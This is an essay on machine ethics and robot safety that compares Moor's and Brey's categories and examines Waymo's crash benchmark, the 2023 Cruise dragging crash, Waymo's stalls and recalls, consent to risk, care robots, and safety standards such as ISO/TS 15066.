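If having ethical effects is enough to make a machine an ethical agent, almost every electrical appliance is one. Formosa and Ryan point out in *Making Moral Machines* that a "dumb kettle" can burn your hand, which makes it an ethical impact agent. But a kettle does not act in any meaningful sense. It has little or no interactivity, autonomy or adaptability, the three criteria for an artificial agent that they take from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders. They conclude that "agent" makes little sense at this level, and they reserve "artificial moral agent" for Moor's explicit and full kinds. That excludes even a kettle with a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it draws too much current, which is only an implicit agent.

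If "ethical impact agent" means only "thing with ethically important effects", then "agent" adds nothing to "thing". Moor could reply that he called this the weakest sense of the term and meant it to draw attention to consequences, not to praise simple devices such as kettles. That answers the objection that the label is silly, but not the objection that the word "agent" is redundant.

The objection is about the category, though, and some machines in it are much more like agents than others. A robot jockey is nearly as passive as the kettle, since its arm moves when someone presses a button. A robotaxi is more like an agent because it chooses its own path, but that would be equally true on an empty test track, where it could not help or harm anybody.

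### Moral factors instead of agents

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, takes the effects of artefacts seriously without calling them agents. He was responding to philosophers who had gone further than Moor. Bruno Latour had argued that morality is located partly in things, because a speed bump enforces the same rule as a police officer waving cars down. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson had added that a speed bump, unlike a pothole, is directed at cars because its designers meant it to slow them, and that this makes it a kind of moral agent.

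Brey agrees that the speed bump matters morally and that philosophers had neglected such things, but he objects to calling it a moral agent. In the standard sense, a moral agent acts with reference to right and wrong, and other people expect it to behave morally and hold it responsible for what it does. Stretching the term to cover speed bumps hides differences that people rely on. You can argue with a police officer or blame her, but you can only rebuild a speed bump or dig it up. The intention to slow traffic belongs to the engineers and traffic authorities.

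His alternative, structural ethics, studies whole arrangements of people and things. Anything in the arrangement that helps determine a morally important outcome, or how someone behaves, is a *moral factor*. A factor is positive or negative relative to some moral principle, and intentional or accidental depending on whether anyone meant it to contribute that way. If the principle is that cars should drive safely, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, a pothole that happens to slow drivers is an accidental positive one, and oil that somebody pours on the road is an intentional negative one.

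By this account, the robot jockey is a positive factor relative to the principle that children should not do dangerous work, and may be a negative one relative to the welfare of camels. The law, UNICEF, the price of a robot and the men in the cars are factors too. This description is more informative than "ethical impact agent" because it helps people ask which part of the arrangement to change. It also leaves responsibility with people rather than artefacts, and Brey thinks that tracing each factor's contribution can help divide that responsibility among those involved.

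The new vocabulary has drawbacks too. "Moral factor" is at least as broad as Moor's category, since it covers kettles, potholes and police officers. The breadth is less misleading, because nobody expects a factor to act, but it puts a robotaxi in the same class as a speed bump, even though only the robotaxi selects what to do. Brey has a separate name, "quasi-moral agent", for machines that can deliberate about morality without being responsible. A car that selects its movements without considering ethics has no name of its own, though it can at least count as an implicit agent in Moor's scheme. "Factor" seems the better word for the robot jockey. It is also accurate for the robotaxi, but it leaves out the car's ability to select what to do, which is why people ask about machine ethics at all.

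### Compared with what?

Calling an effect good or bad requires a baseline, an account of what would have happened otherwise. The judgment can depend heavily on that baseline, as the robot jockeys show. Boddington writes that owners replaced child jockeys with robots, but the Christian Science Monitor reports that in the Gulf the children went home and adults took over first. The races then slowed down and lost their following, until robots revived the sport.

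The effect of the robots depends on what would have happened without them. If Boddington is right, each robot spared a child, but if the newspaper is right, each one put an adult out of a job and helped children at most by giving owners less reason to bring them back. Anti-Slavery International argued for another comparison in 2006, saying that robots seemed a complicated alternative to fair working conditions for adult jockeys. By that comparison, the robots look like an expensive way to avoid hiring men. If camel racing would otherwise have slowly died out, the robots mainly affected the camels.

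### Waymo's crash record against the human benchmark

On its safety page, Waymo compares its robotaxis' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse, a reduction of 95% (94.8% before rounding). That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 observed. For crashes with any injury, the reduction of 841, or 82.1%, implies about 1,024 expected and 183 observed.

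| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's number | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Although the count is only three, chance is unlikely to explain why it is so far below the benchmark. A standard 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 8.8, which would still be 85% below the benchmark.

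The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. They then weight the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The resulting human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would have been a poor benchmark for either city.

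They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then hits someone has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the human rate of one crash per 200 miles.

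One adjustment works in Waymo's favour. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police. Waymo has to report all of its own crashes, so it raises the human injury rate to make up the difference. The estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but without any correction the expected number would fall only to about 696 and the reduction to about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction. Its weakness is that Waymo counts a case as serious only on the basis of a police report, and lists it as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

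### Objections to the benchmark

One objection is that "human drivers" includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars with poor brakes, so beating their average is a modest achievement for a machine that cannot get drunk. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers. It adds that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

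Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury claims than human drivers, and very little of that gap is because human drivers have older cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found that the robotaxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

A harder problem is that a robotaxi most directly replaces a taxi or ride-hailing driver, not the average driver. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers may drive better than average through practice or worse through fatigue, and Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with them. It also cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark crash rate is too low and Waymo's record is better than it looks, and if they do less, the reverse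 is true.

Waymo's cars also travel empty between passengers, which must lower the injury count somewhat because nobody is inside to be hurt. But this can't be the main explanation for the drop in injury crashes, because airbag crashes fell by as much, and a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

Waymo has not driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes to mean much, and it does not publish one. Instead, it cites a study that replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than its record on the road.

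Together, these objections could move the figures by several points in either direction, but none seems large enough to raise 183 to 1,024. The car very probably reduces injuries, and it would reduce them just as much if its software treated every pedestrian as a moving obstacle.

### What the totals leave out

A total does not show who bears the remaining harm. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) are rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The page does not assign fault, so it's unclear how often the robotaxi was in front. Each crash counts once, by its worst injury, however many people it hurt and whether they had chosen to ride in a robotaxi or were walking past. The gains also vary by city, with injury crashes 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles.

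It is also impossible to identify the people who benefit, because the 841 crashes they would have been in did not happen. The people hurt in the other 183 crashes can be identified, and some of them might never have been hurt if humans had done all the driving. The overall reduction in crashes is a strong reason to want robotaxis on the road, but it does little to answer an injured person who asks why a particular car hit her.

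The comparison also leaves out crashes that a robotaxi helps cause without being hit. Police records do not count vehicles that were not hit, so Waymo excludes these crashes from its own total for consistency. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the cars behind it collide only with one another, as could happen in a chain reaction like the one in Denver, the crash is not counted against the robotaxi.

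The benchmark measures only crashes. It does not count lost income for ride-hailing drivers, added congestion or lost bus passengers. These effects depend on how people would have travelled without the robotaxi.

The effect of robotaxis on safety also depends on which trips they replace. At about 18% of the human crash rate, they add more injury crashes than they prevent once they drive more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace. Waymo is mistaken in calculating that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. If most passengers would otherwise have driven or called a ride-hailing car, Waymo is far below the 5.6-mile ratio. But when a passenger would otherwise have walked or caught a train that was running anyway, the trip replaces no human driving, so it adds a little risk to the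 streets however well the car drives.

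## What changes when the machine has a body and works in public?

A robot shares space with people, so a mistake in its software can break someone's leg. It often has to act before anyone can advise it, and many of the people it might hurt are not its customers. As a result, seemingly technical settings, such as when to brake or how long to wait, become choices about whose interests come first.

### Harm that nobody can undo

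A machine with a body can injure people, and its maker can't reverse an injury the way a bank can return money it took from an account by mistake. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, but the recall did nothing for her injuries.

Engineers cannot undo physical harm, so they have to decide beforehand how much evidence of danger should make a machine act. Suppose a car's sensors detect something small and pale on the road at dusk, and the software estimates a 2% chance that it is a child and a 98% chance that it is a plastic bag. If the car brakes hard for a bag, the driver behind may run into it. If it never brakes at 2%, it will hit a child about once in every 50 such encounters. Better sensors would make these cases rarer, but measurement cannot settle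 whether 2% is enough to brake for, because that depends on how much worse it is to hit a child than to cause a rear-end collision. In a trained system, the penalties that engineers chose for training may imply an answer they never discussed.

### Decisions in fractions of a second

The Cruise crash is unusually well documented because Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, a legal review by the firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined them into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

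At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at 5th and Market Streets. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph.

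While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the Cruise car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, still considers speeding up inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching pedestrians in crosswalks to slow down or do whatever else safety requires. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its forecasts of her path and the Nissan's were consistent with the two colliding. The software did not account for that possibility, and it did not predict that either of them would enter the Cruise car's lane.

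She landed about 21.5 feet ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her, while Koopman reads Exponent's own stopping calculations as showing that immediate braking would have prevented contact. A rough calculation narrowly supports Koopman. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 27 feet a second. A hard stop from that speed on a dry road, at 0.8 g, takes about 14 feet, which leaves about 7 feet, or just over a quarter of a second, for the software and brakes to respond. A human driver who needed a second to react would have reached her before touching the brake pedal. The car sent its braking command only a quarter of a second before impact.

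A driver with 0.78 seconds to act deserves a lot of forgiveness, because nobody can deliberate that quickly. The engineers who decided how the car should behave near a pedestrian stuck in the next lane had far longer, so they don't have the same excuse. Some Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect a car to track a person through such a crash. They may be right about this exact sequence, but a car can slow down beside someone stranded in traffic without predicting which way she will be thrown.

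### Why a moving machine cannot abstain

A car in traffic cannot abstain from a decision as an undecided committee member can, because continuing, braking, swerving and staying where it is all affect the people around it.

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with the woman underneath it. About one-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. It dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped with a tire on her leg 8.8 seconds after the impact.

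The car moved because its software was directing it to a minimal risk condition. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after the most serious collisions and to pull over to the outermost lane after less serious ones. According to Exponent, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should still have stayed where it was, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

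The car stopped when it did only because the woman's body made its wheels turn unevenly, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. It added that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

After a crash, pulling over is usually sensible because a car at the curb is less likely to cause another crash than one in a traffic lane. But it is dangerous if someone may be under the car. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition", the term for a stable stop, need not carry minimal risk. He recommends locating every nearby pedestrian before the car moves, and waiting briefly for a remote worker's help after a collision. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona were connected within five seconds,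 but by then the car was already dragging a pedestrian.

A rule to stay put also causes problems. San Francisco had been complaining for months about robotaxis that stopped in the road. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation given two months before the crash, describes unexpected stops by Cruise cars that lasted from minutes to hours. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly. He has no document that proves it, but his suggestion is plausible. If he is right, pressure to prevent one harm made another more likely.

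### Robotaxis that stop in the way

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and they waited in the road for a response.

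More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymos also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency crews. The number of separate cars may be lower than reported, since ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car could have stopped more than once.

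Each stop was defensible by itself, since it is reasonable for a car to wait for human confirmation when its software can't confidently assess a dark, crowded intersection. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems mostly right, although the same staffing problem would have done much less harm if the cars had waited at the curb.

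Ordinary emergencies can cause similar trouble. A fire department spokesman said in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) that fire engines had ended up "nose to nose" with Waymos that detected the siren and stopped. The cars detected the emergency vehicle but responded wrongly. Stopping would be right at the side of a wide road, but in a narrow street the car needs to reverse. A firefighter can wave to get a human driver to back up. The City & County of San Francisco noted in 2023 that eye contact, gestures and conversation were much faster than the substitutes available with a driverless car, such as calling customer service.

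In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews. It said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", which is reasonable because a city has fires and medical emergencies every day.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes Waymo robotaxis that failed to stay stopped for school buses with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between late September and mid-November 2025. The company changed the software so that it would no longer "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stationary for the bus. The old ordering put other motorists' convenience ahead of the safety of children crossing the road. The cars followed this ordering even though probably nobody at Waymo would have defended it if asked directly.

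### One choice repeated across a fleet

A human driver who passes a stopped school bus endangers the children at that stop, but a fault in a fleet's software may make every car that runs it do the same. The school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles in June 2026 after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

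Rare situations matter more for a fleet than for a single driver. Suppose a combination of events occurs once in a million miles of driving. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years and could reasonably never think about it. By June 2026, Waymo's fleet had driven far enough to meet it about 271 times. Cruise's chief executive called the October crash an "extremely rare event" when justifying the decision to keep the other cars on the road, but a company planning to run thousands of cars should expect such events.

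The cars in a fleet can also fail together. Human drivers respond in different ways when traffic lights go out, so they rarely all stop at once. According to KQED, Waymo said in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio can work when cars need help at different times, but not when a single event stops hundreds of them, which is likely to be when emergency crews most need clear streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis after an earthquake, flood or fire. A company could have an excellent crash record for years without learning how its fleet would behave in such an emergency.

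Repetition can also help, because one correction can reach every car. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional outages so that the cars would cross intersections with failed traffic lights more decisively. No city could retrain all its human drivers that quickly. But a correction can also fall short in every car at once. Waymo finished the school bus update by November 17, 2025, and the NTSB is investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin in January 2026.

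### When is it permissible to impose a risk without consent?

Unlike passengers, the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around a robotaxi have not chosen to be involved. KQED reports that at the hearing on the power cut, a union official read a statement from her daughter, whose dog had to be put down after a Waymo hit it. The daughter said that safety should "never be tested on real people in real time".

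Taken literally, that principle would also keep learner drivers off the road. Nobody who drives to work has the consent of everyone they pass, so if consent were always necessary, all driving would be wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that individuals have very strong rights against being harmed, struggled to say how unlikely a harm must be for risking it not to violate those rights. Any cutoff looks arbitrary, and a cutoff for single encounters also works badly for fleets. If each encounter carries a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, the risk in any one encounter is tiny, but a fleet can be expected to injure ten people over ten million encounters.

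Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, offers a better test. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving passes this test at least roughly, since most people whom other drivers put at risk also benefit from the roads. With robotaxis, the exchange is less equal, because a company collects the fares but faces no physical risk itself. Still, a pedestrian who never takes a robotaxi can benefit from one that replaces a more dangerous human driver.

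Whether a risk is permissible must also depend on what would be lost by avoiding it. Cruise gained very little by having its car move off within a twentieth of a second instead of waiting for someone to look at the video. Even if the chance that a person was trapped was tiny, clearing the road a few seconds sooner did not justify the risk.

Reducing the total amount of harm is a powerful argument for robotaxis if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose human drivers injure ten pedestrians a year in a district of 10,000 people, and robotaxis would injure four. Each person's annual chance of injury would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, so everyone would have a good reason to accept the change in advance, including the four who will be injured. The argument doesn't require knowingly sacrificing anyone for the benefit of others.

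Fewer total injuries benefit everyone only if the reduction in risk is spread evenly. Suppose that 200 residents use wheelchairs, that human drivers injure one of them each year, and that robotaxis would injure three because their software is worse at predicting how wheelchairs move. Total injuries would still fall from ten a year to four, but a wheelchair user's risk would triple. It would be false to tell her that the system works to her advantage. The company would owe her a fix before it could use the lower total to justify the system.

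In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) treats safety and rights as separate matters. He argues that fewer accidents may create a moral obligation to introduce automated driving, but that society must also avoid creating new, unpredictable risks to life. He lists the problem of "new victims" under the right to physical integrity. The even-spread argument partly answers this concern, but only for measured risks. Before December 2025, for example, nobody could have told San Franciscans how much a power cut might delay an ambulance.

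A good overall record doesn't excuse avoidable mistakes. A surgeon whose patients die half as often as average still has to check that no sponges are left inside them. In a newsletter post about robotaxis in Britain, O'Malley (2026) defends them by citing their safety record, but overstates it by writing that "nobody is dying or getting hurt". Waymo's own figures include injury crashes, though the comparison with human drivers is still strong enough to support O'Malley's argument.

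No company can ask every pedestrian for consent, so governments decide on the public's behalf. In San Francisco, local officials have little say because the state of California holds most of the power to regulate autonomous vehicles. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, complained in The Voice of San Francisco that the city cannot regulate Waymo or its competitors.

A regulator's permission also means little if the regulator lacks the facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3, 2023. According to Quinn Emanuel's review, Cruise relied on a video and did not raise the dragging itself, and internet problems probably spoiled the video in three of the meetings. The lawyers did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead anyone. If public permission is to stand in for individual consent, the public also has to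 be able to withdraw it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the briefings. It also barred Waymo from freeways shortly before the November 2026 recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

### Robots on pavements and in homes

Delivery robots are light and slow, so they are unlikely to kill anyone, but they can do harm even when they aren't moving. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the curb ramp she needed to get out of the road as the traffic lights were changing. Most pedestrians could have stepped around the robot, but it left her in front of the traffic, even though its designers may have thought it was waiting safely.

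Stopping can be even harder in a home. If a care robot detects a fault while lifting a patient out of bed, freezing would leave him hanging in the air. A two-legged humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting its power may bring it down on whoever is beside it. Engineers have to design a safe way to finish or abandon each movement, though some movements may not have one.

Consent can be hard to get even in a home, where somebody bought the robot or agreed to have it there. The buyer cannot consent for a visiting neighbour, and a patient with dementia may not understand what she has agreed to. Children are likely to treat a humanoid as a playmate, even if the manual warns against it.

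A robot's appearance affects how much people rely on it. In a 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just watched it make navigation mistakes. The robot carried a lit sign identifying it as an emergency guide, though it did not look especially human. The volunteers may have guessed that the emergency was staged, which would make following the robot less reckless. Even so, the result suggests that people can trust a robot because of its apparent role even when they have just seen it perform badly.

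A face and hands may have a similar effect. An elderly man who sees a humanoid with sturdy arms might reasonably expect it to catch him if he stumbles, and lean towards it instead of holding the banister. If it can't catch him, its arms have made him less safe. Eyes that seem to follow a person suggest that the robot has noticed her, so a designer who adds them should make their movement match what the sensors detect. Some trust is useful, since a patient who is frightened of a helpful robot will refuse its help. Designers should therefore make a robot look about as capable as it is.

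A machine's appearance can also mislead people about who is in control. On June 27, 2026, a Waymo hit a motorcyclist on the Old Kent Road in London, and many people online took a photograph of the scene as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. Waymo told O'Malley that an employee had been driving the car manually.

### Can software without a body do as much harm?

One objection is that software can ruin lives without a body, and has already done far more harm this way than any delivery robot. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system that falsely showed money missing. Some went to prison, and some killed themselves.

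The objection is right about the scale of harm, and several other features are matters of degree too. Horizon's errors were irreversible for many of its victims and appeared in branches across the country. Automated trading programs make decisions much faster than any car. Lenders use software to score people who never knowingly agreed to it. In one respect a body limits harm, because a robot can injure only people within its reach, while a faulty software update can spread to millions of computers in an hour. People can also see a robot coming and get out of its way.

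A body changes how harm happens. Horizon's false figures hurt people through auditors, prosecutors and judges, any of whom could have questioned the figures. They often failed to, which shows that human involvement is a weak safeguard, but they at least had a chance to prevent the harm. When a robotaxi's software selects the wrong movement, there may be no one who can intervene before somebody is injured.

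Ordinary software can also usually stop without doing much harm. If a program that processes loan applications crashes, the applicants have to wait, which may hurt some of them, but a clerk can take over in the morning. If a car's software crashes at 40 mph, the car keeps moving and may hit something within a few seconds.

Even this difference does not strictly depend on having a body. A program that balances supply and demand on a power grid has no body of its own, but it cannot safely stop halfway through a surge, and a wrong command can cut power to someone's ventilator. It monitors the world through sensors and acts on it through switches, so the program and the grid together nearly fit Müller's description of a robot.

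## When is a robot or car ethical by design alone?

Winfield's example of an implicit ethical agent, in Robohub, is a robot that stops when somebody walks in front of it. Its designers, not the robot, did the ethical reasoning when they decided how close a person could come before it stopped, how hard it should brake and how long it should wait before moving again. Most such decisions look like ordinary engineering.

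### Limits on force, speed and place

The most reliable limits are physical. A robot arm whose motor is too weak to break a finger will not break one, even if its software fails completely. Safety engineers therefore try to remove a hazard before they try to guard against it, and they treat a warning label as a last resort. But a care robot that lifts patients out of bed needs a motor strong enough to hurt them. Its designers have to limit its force and speed in software, which works only as long as the sensors do.

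An emergency stop lets anyone nearby decide when to halt the robot, but designers still have to choose what the button does. It can cut the power at once or keep the power on until the robot has come to rest. The second option takes longer, but it may prevent a raised arm from dropping on someone.

Driving systems also have limits on where and when they may work, which engineers call the operational design domain. A robotaxi company may restrict its cars to streets it has mapped in detail and keep them parked in heavy snow. This easily prevents mistakes such as misjudging an icy hill, but people who live outside the mapped area or need a ride in the snow can't use the cars. The company usually decides whether the extra safety is worth that loss of service.

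Traffic rules can work as constraints on the planner, which discards any movement that would break a rule and then compares the rest. If these constraints are absolute, a car stuck behind a truck double-parked beside a solid centre line must wait until the truck moves. Engineers therefore allow exceptions, and every exception ranks a rule below something else, such as keeping traffic moving. The minimal risk condition also involves a ranking, because somebody has to decide which faults justify stopping in the lane and which justify driving to the shoulder.

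A machine can have all these features without ever comparing one person's risk with another's, as some research planners do.

### Safety standards and ethical hazards

ISO 13482, an international standard first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people (such as powered leg braces), and robots that carry people. The revision widens the scope to service robots in general. Manufacturers have to list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the injuries would be, and reduce each risk to an acceptable level. The hazards include wrong decisions by the robot's software as well as sharp edges and faulty batteries.

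The manufacturer must largely decide what "acceptable" means, because no standard can provide a way to calculate how small the chance of a broken hip must be before a robot's help is worth having.

Even when a standard gives exact numbers, someone had to choose what to measure. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, allows a robot to press on a hand with a steady force of up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, and on a face with up to 65 newtons. The limits come from tests of how much pressure it took to cause pain in 100 healthy adults. The committee therefore chose to base the limits on pain rather than bruising or fracture, and to use healthy adults to represent everyone. Those choices are reasonable in a factory, but in a care home the same push might injure an 85-year-old with brittle bones.

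BS 8611 (2016, current edition 2023), a British guide that Winfield helped to draft, extends this method beyond physical injury. It defines ethical harm as damage to psychological, social or environmental wellbeing, and advises designers to look for ethical hazards just as they look for sharp edges. Examples include deceiving users, invading their privacy and encouraging them to depend too much on the robot.

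A person with dementia may come to believe that a companion robot is fond of her, and limits on the robot's force cannot prevent this. Designers could make the robot look less like a pet, but it might then comfort her less. Engineers can compare the severity of a bruise and a fracture, but they have no agreed scale for comparing a comforting illusion with loneliness. BS 8611 guides designers in considering this trade-off, but manufacturers can ignore it because it is only guidance. Even if they follow it carefully, the robot is still an implicit agent because its makers made the ethical judgments.

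### How much room should a car give a cyclist?

Settings that nobody labels as ethical can involve similar choices. California requires drivers to leave at least three feet when they pass a cyclist, while Britain's Highway Code advises at least 1.5 metres, or about five feet, at speeds up to 30 mph. The two governments balanced the interests of cyclists and everyone else differently.

The difference between a three-foot and a five-foot gap matters on a narrow road. Suppose that each lane is 12 feet wide, the cyclist's outer elbow is three feet from the curb, and the robotaxi is seven feet wide including its mirrors. If the robotaxi leaves a three-foot gap, it crosses the centre line by a foot. An oncoming car of the same width, in the middle of its own lane, would pass it with a foot and a half to spare. Each extra inch for the cyclist reduces that space by an inch. With a five-foot gap the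 two cars would collide, so the robotaxi has to wait.

Waiting also has drawbacks. A car that follows a 12 mph cyclist for a quarter of a mile, instead of driving at 25 mph, loses 39 seconds. The cyclist's safety justifies that short delay, but an impatient driver behind may try to overtake both the car and the cyclist.

The gap is only one of several numbers that somebody has to fix.

| Setting | Cost of a more cautious value | Who fixes it |
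|---|---|---|
| Gap beside the cyclist | Less room for oncoming traffic, or a longer wait | Lawmakers set a minimum; the company's engineers choose anything above it |
| Clear road needed before crossing the centre line | Missed chances to pass | Engineers |
| Speed while passing | More time in the oncoming lane | Lawmakers set a maximum; engineers choose a speed below it |
| Time spent following before trying another route | A longer trip for the passenger | Engineers and managers |
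| Confidence needed to treat an object as a cyclist | Needless braking for things that are not cyclists | Engineers, partly through the training data |

In the second row, a car going 25 mph takes about four seconds to get from 30 feet behind the cyclist to 30 feet ahead. In that time, it and an oncoming car at the same speed travel a combined 310 feet or so. The car therefore needs at least that much clear road to pass, and the engineers must decide how much to add.

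A company could say that it obeys the law and leaves ethics to lawmakers. It would then adopt the lawmakers' judgment about the gap, but it would still have to make most of the other choices in the table. The cyclist can influence any of these choices only by voting.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

A stopped school bus should be an easy case for built-in ethics. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, though the details vary. Lawmakers have already decided that the children's safety outweighs the delay, and the bus has lights and a folding stop arm to signal when drivers must stop.

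In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced this error to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and these had not caused the problem before. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. In the first case Waymo knows of, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had folded back.

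The cars had a good reason to move, since getting out of a bus's way is considerate, and a good reason to stay still, since that protects children. They failed because the software gave priority to the less important reason. Waymo wrote that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", but that reasoning was about whether the car was obstructing the bus. Nothing in the report suggests that the software weighed the bus's progress against the danger to a child.

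NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an evaluation on October 17 after media reports of an incident in Atlanta. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month. On October 30 a company committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. On December 2 the company's safety board reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to issue a recall. By the time Waymo filed the recall on December 10, every affected vehicle had the new software. Waymo reported no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

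The school district in Austin, Texas, was less satisfied. It documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* quotes a letter of November 20 in which the district put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. The district said five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. These are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo had only begun installing them that day and some cars may still have had the old software.

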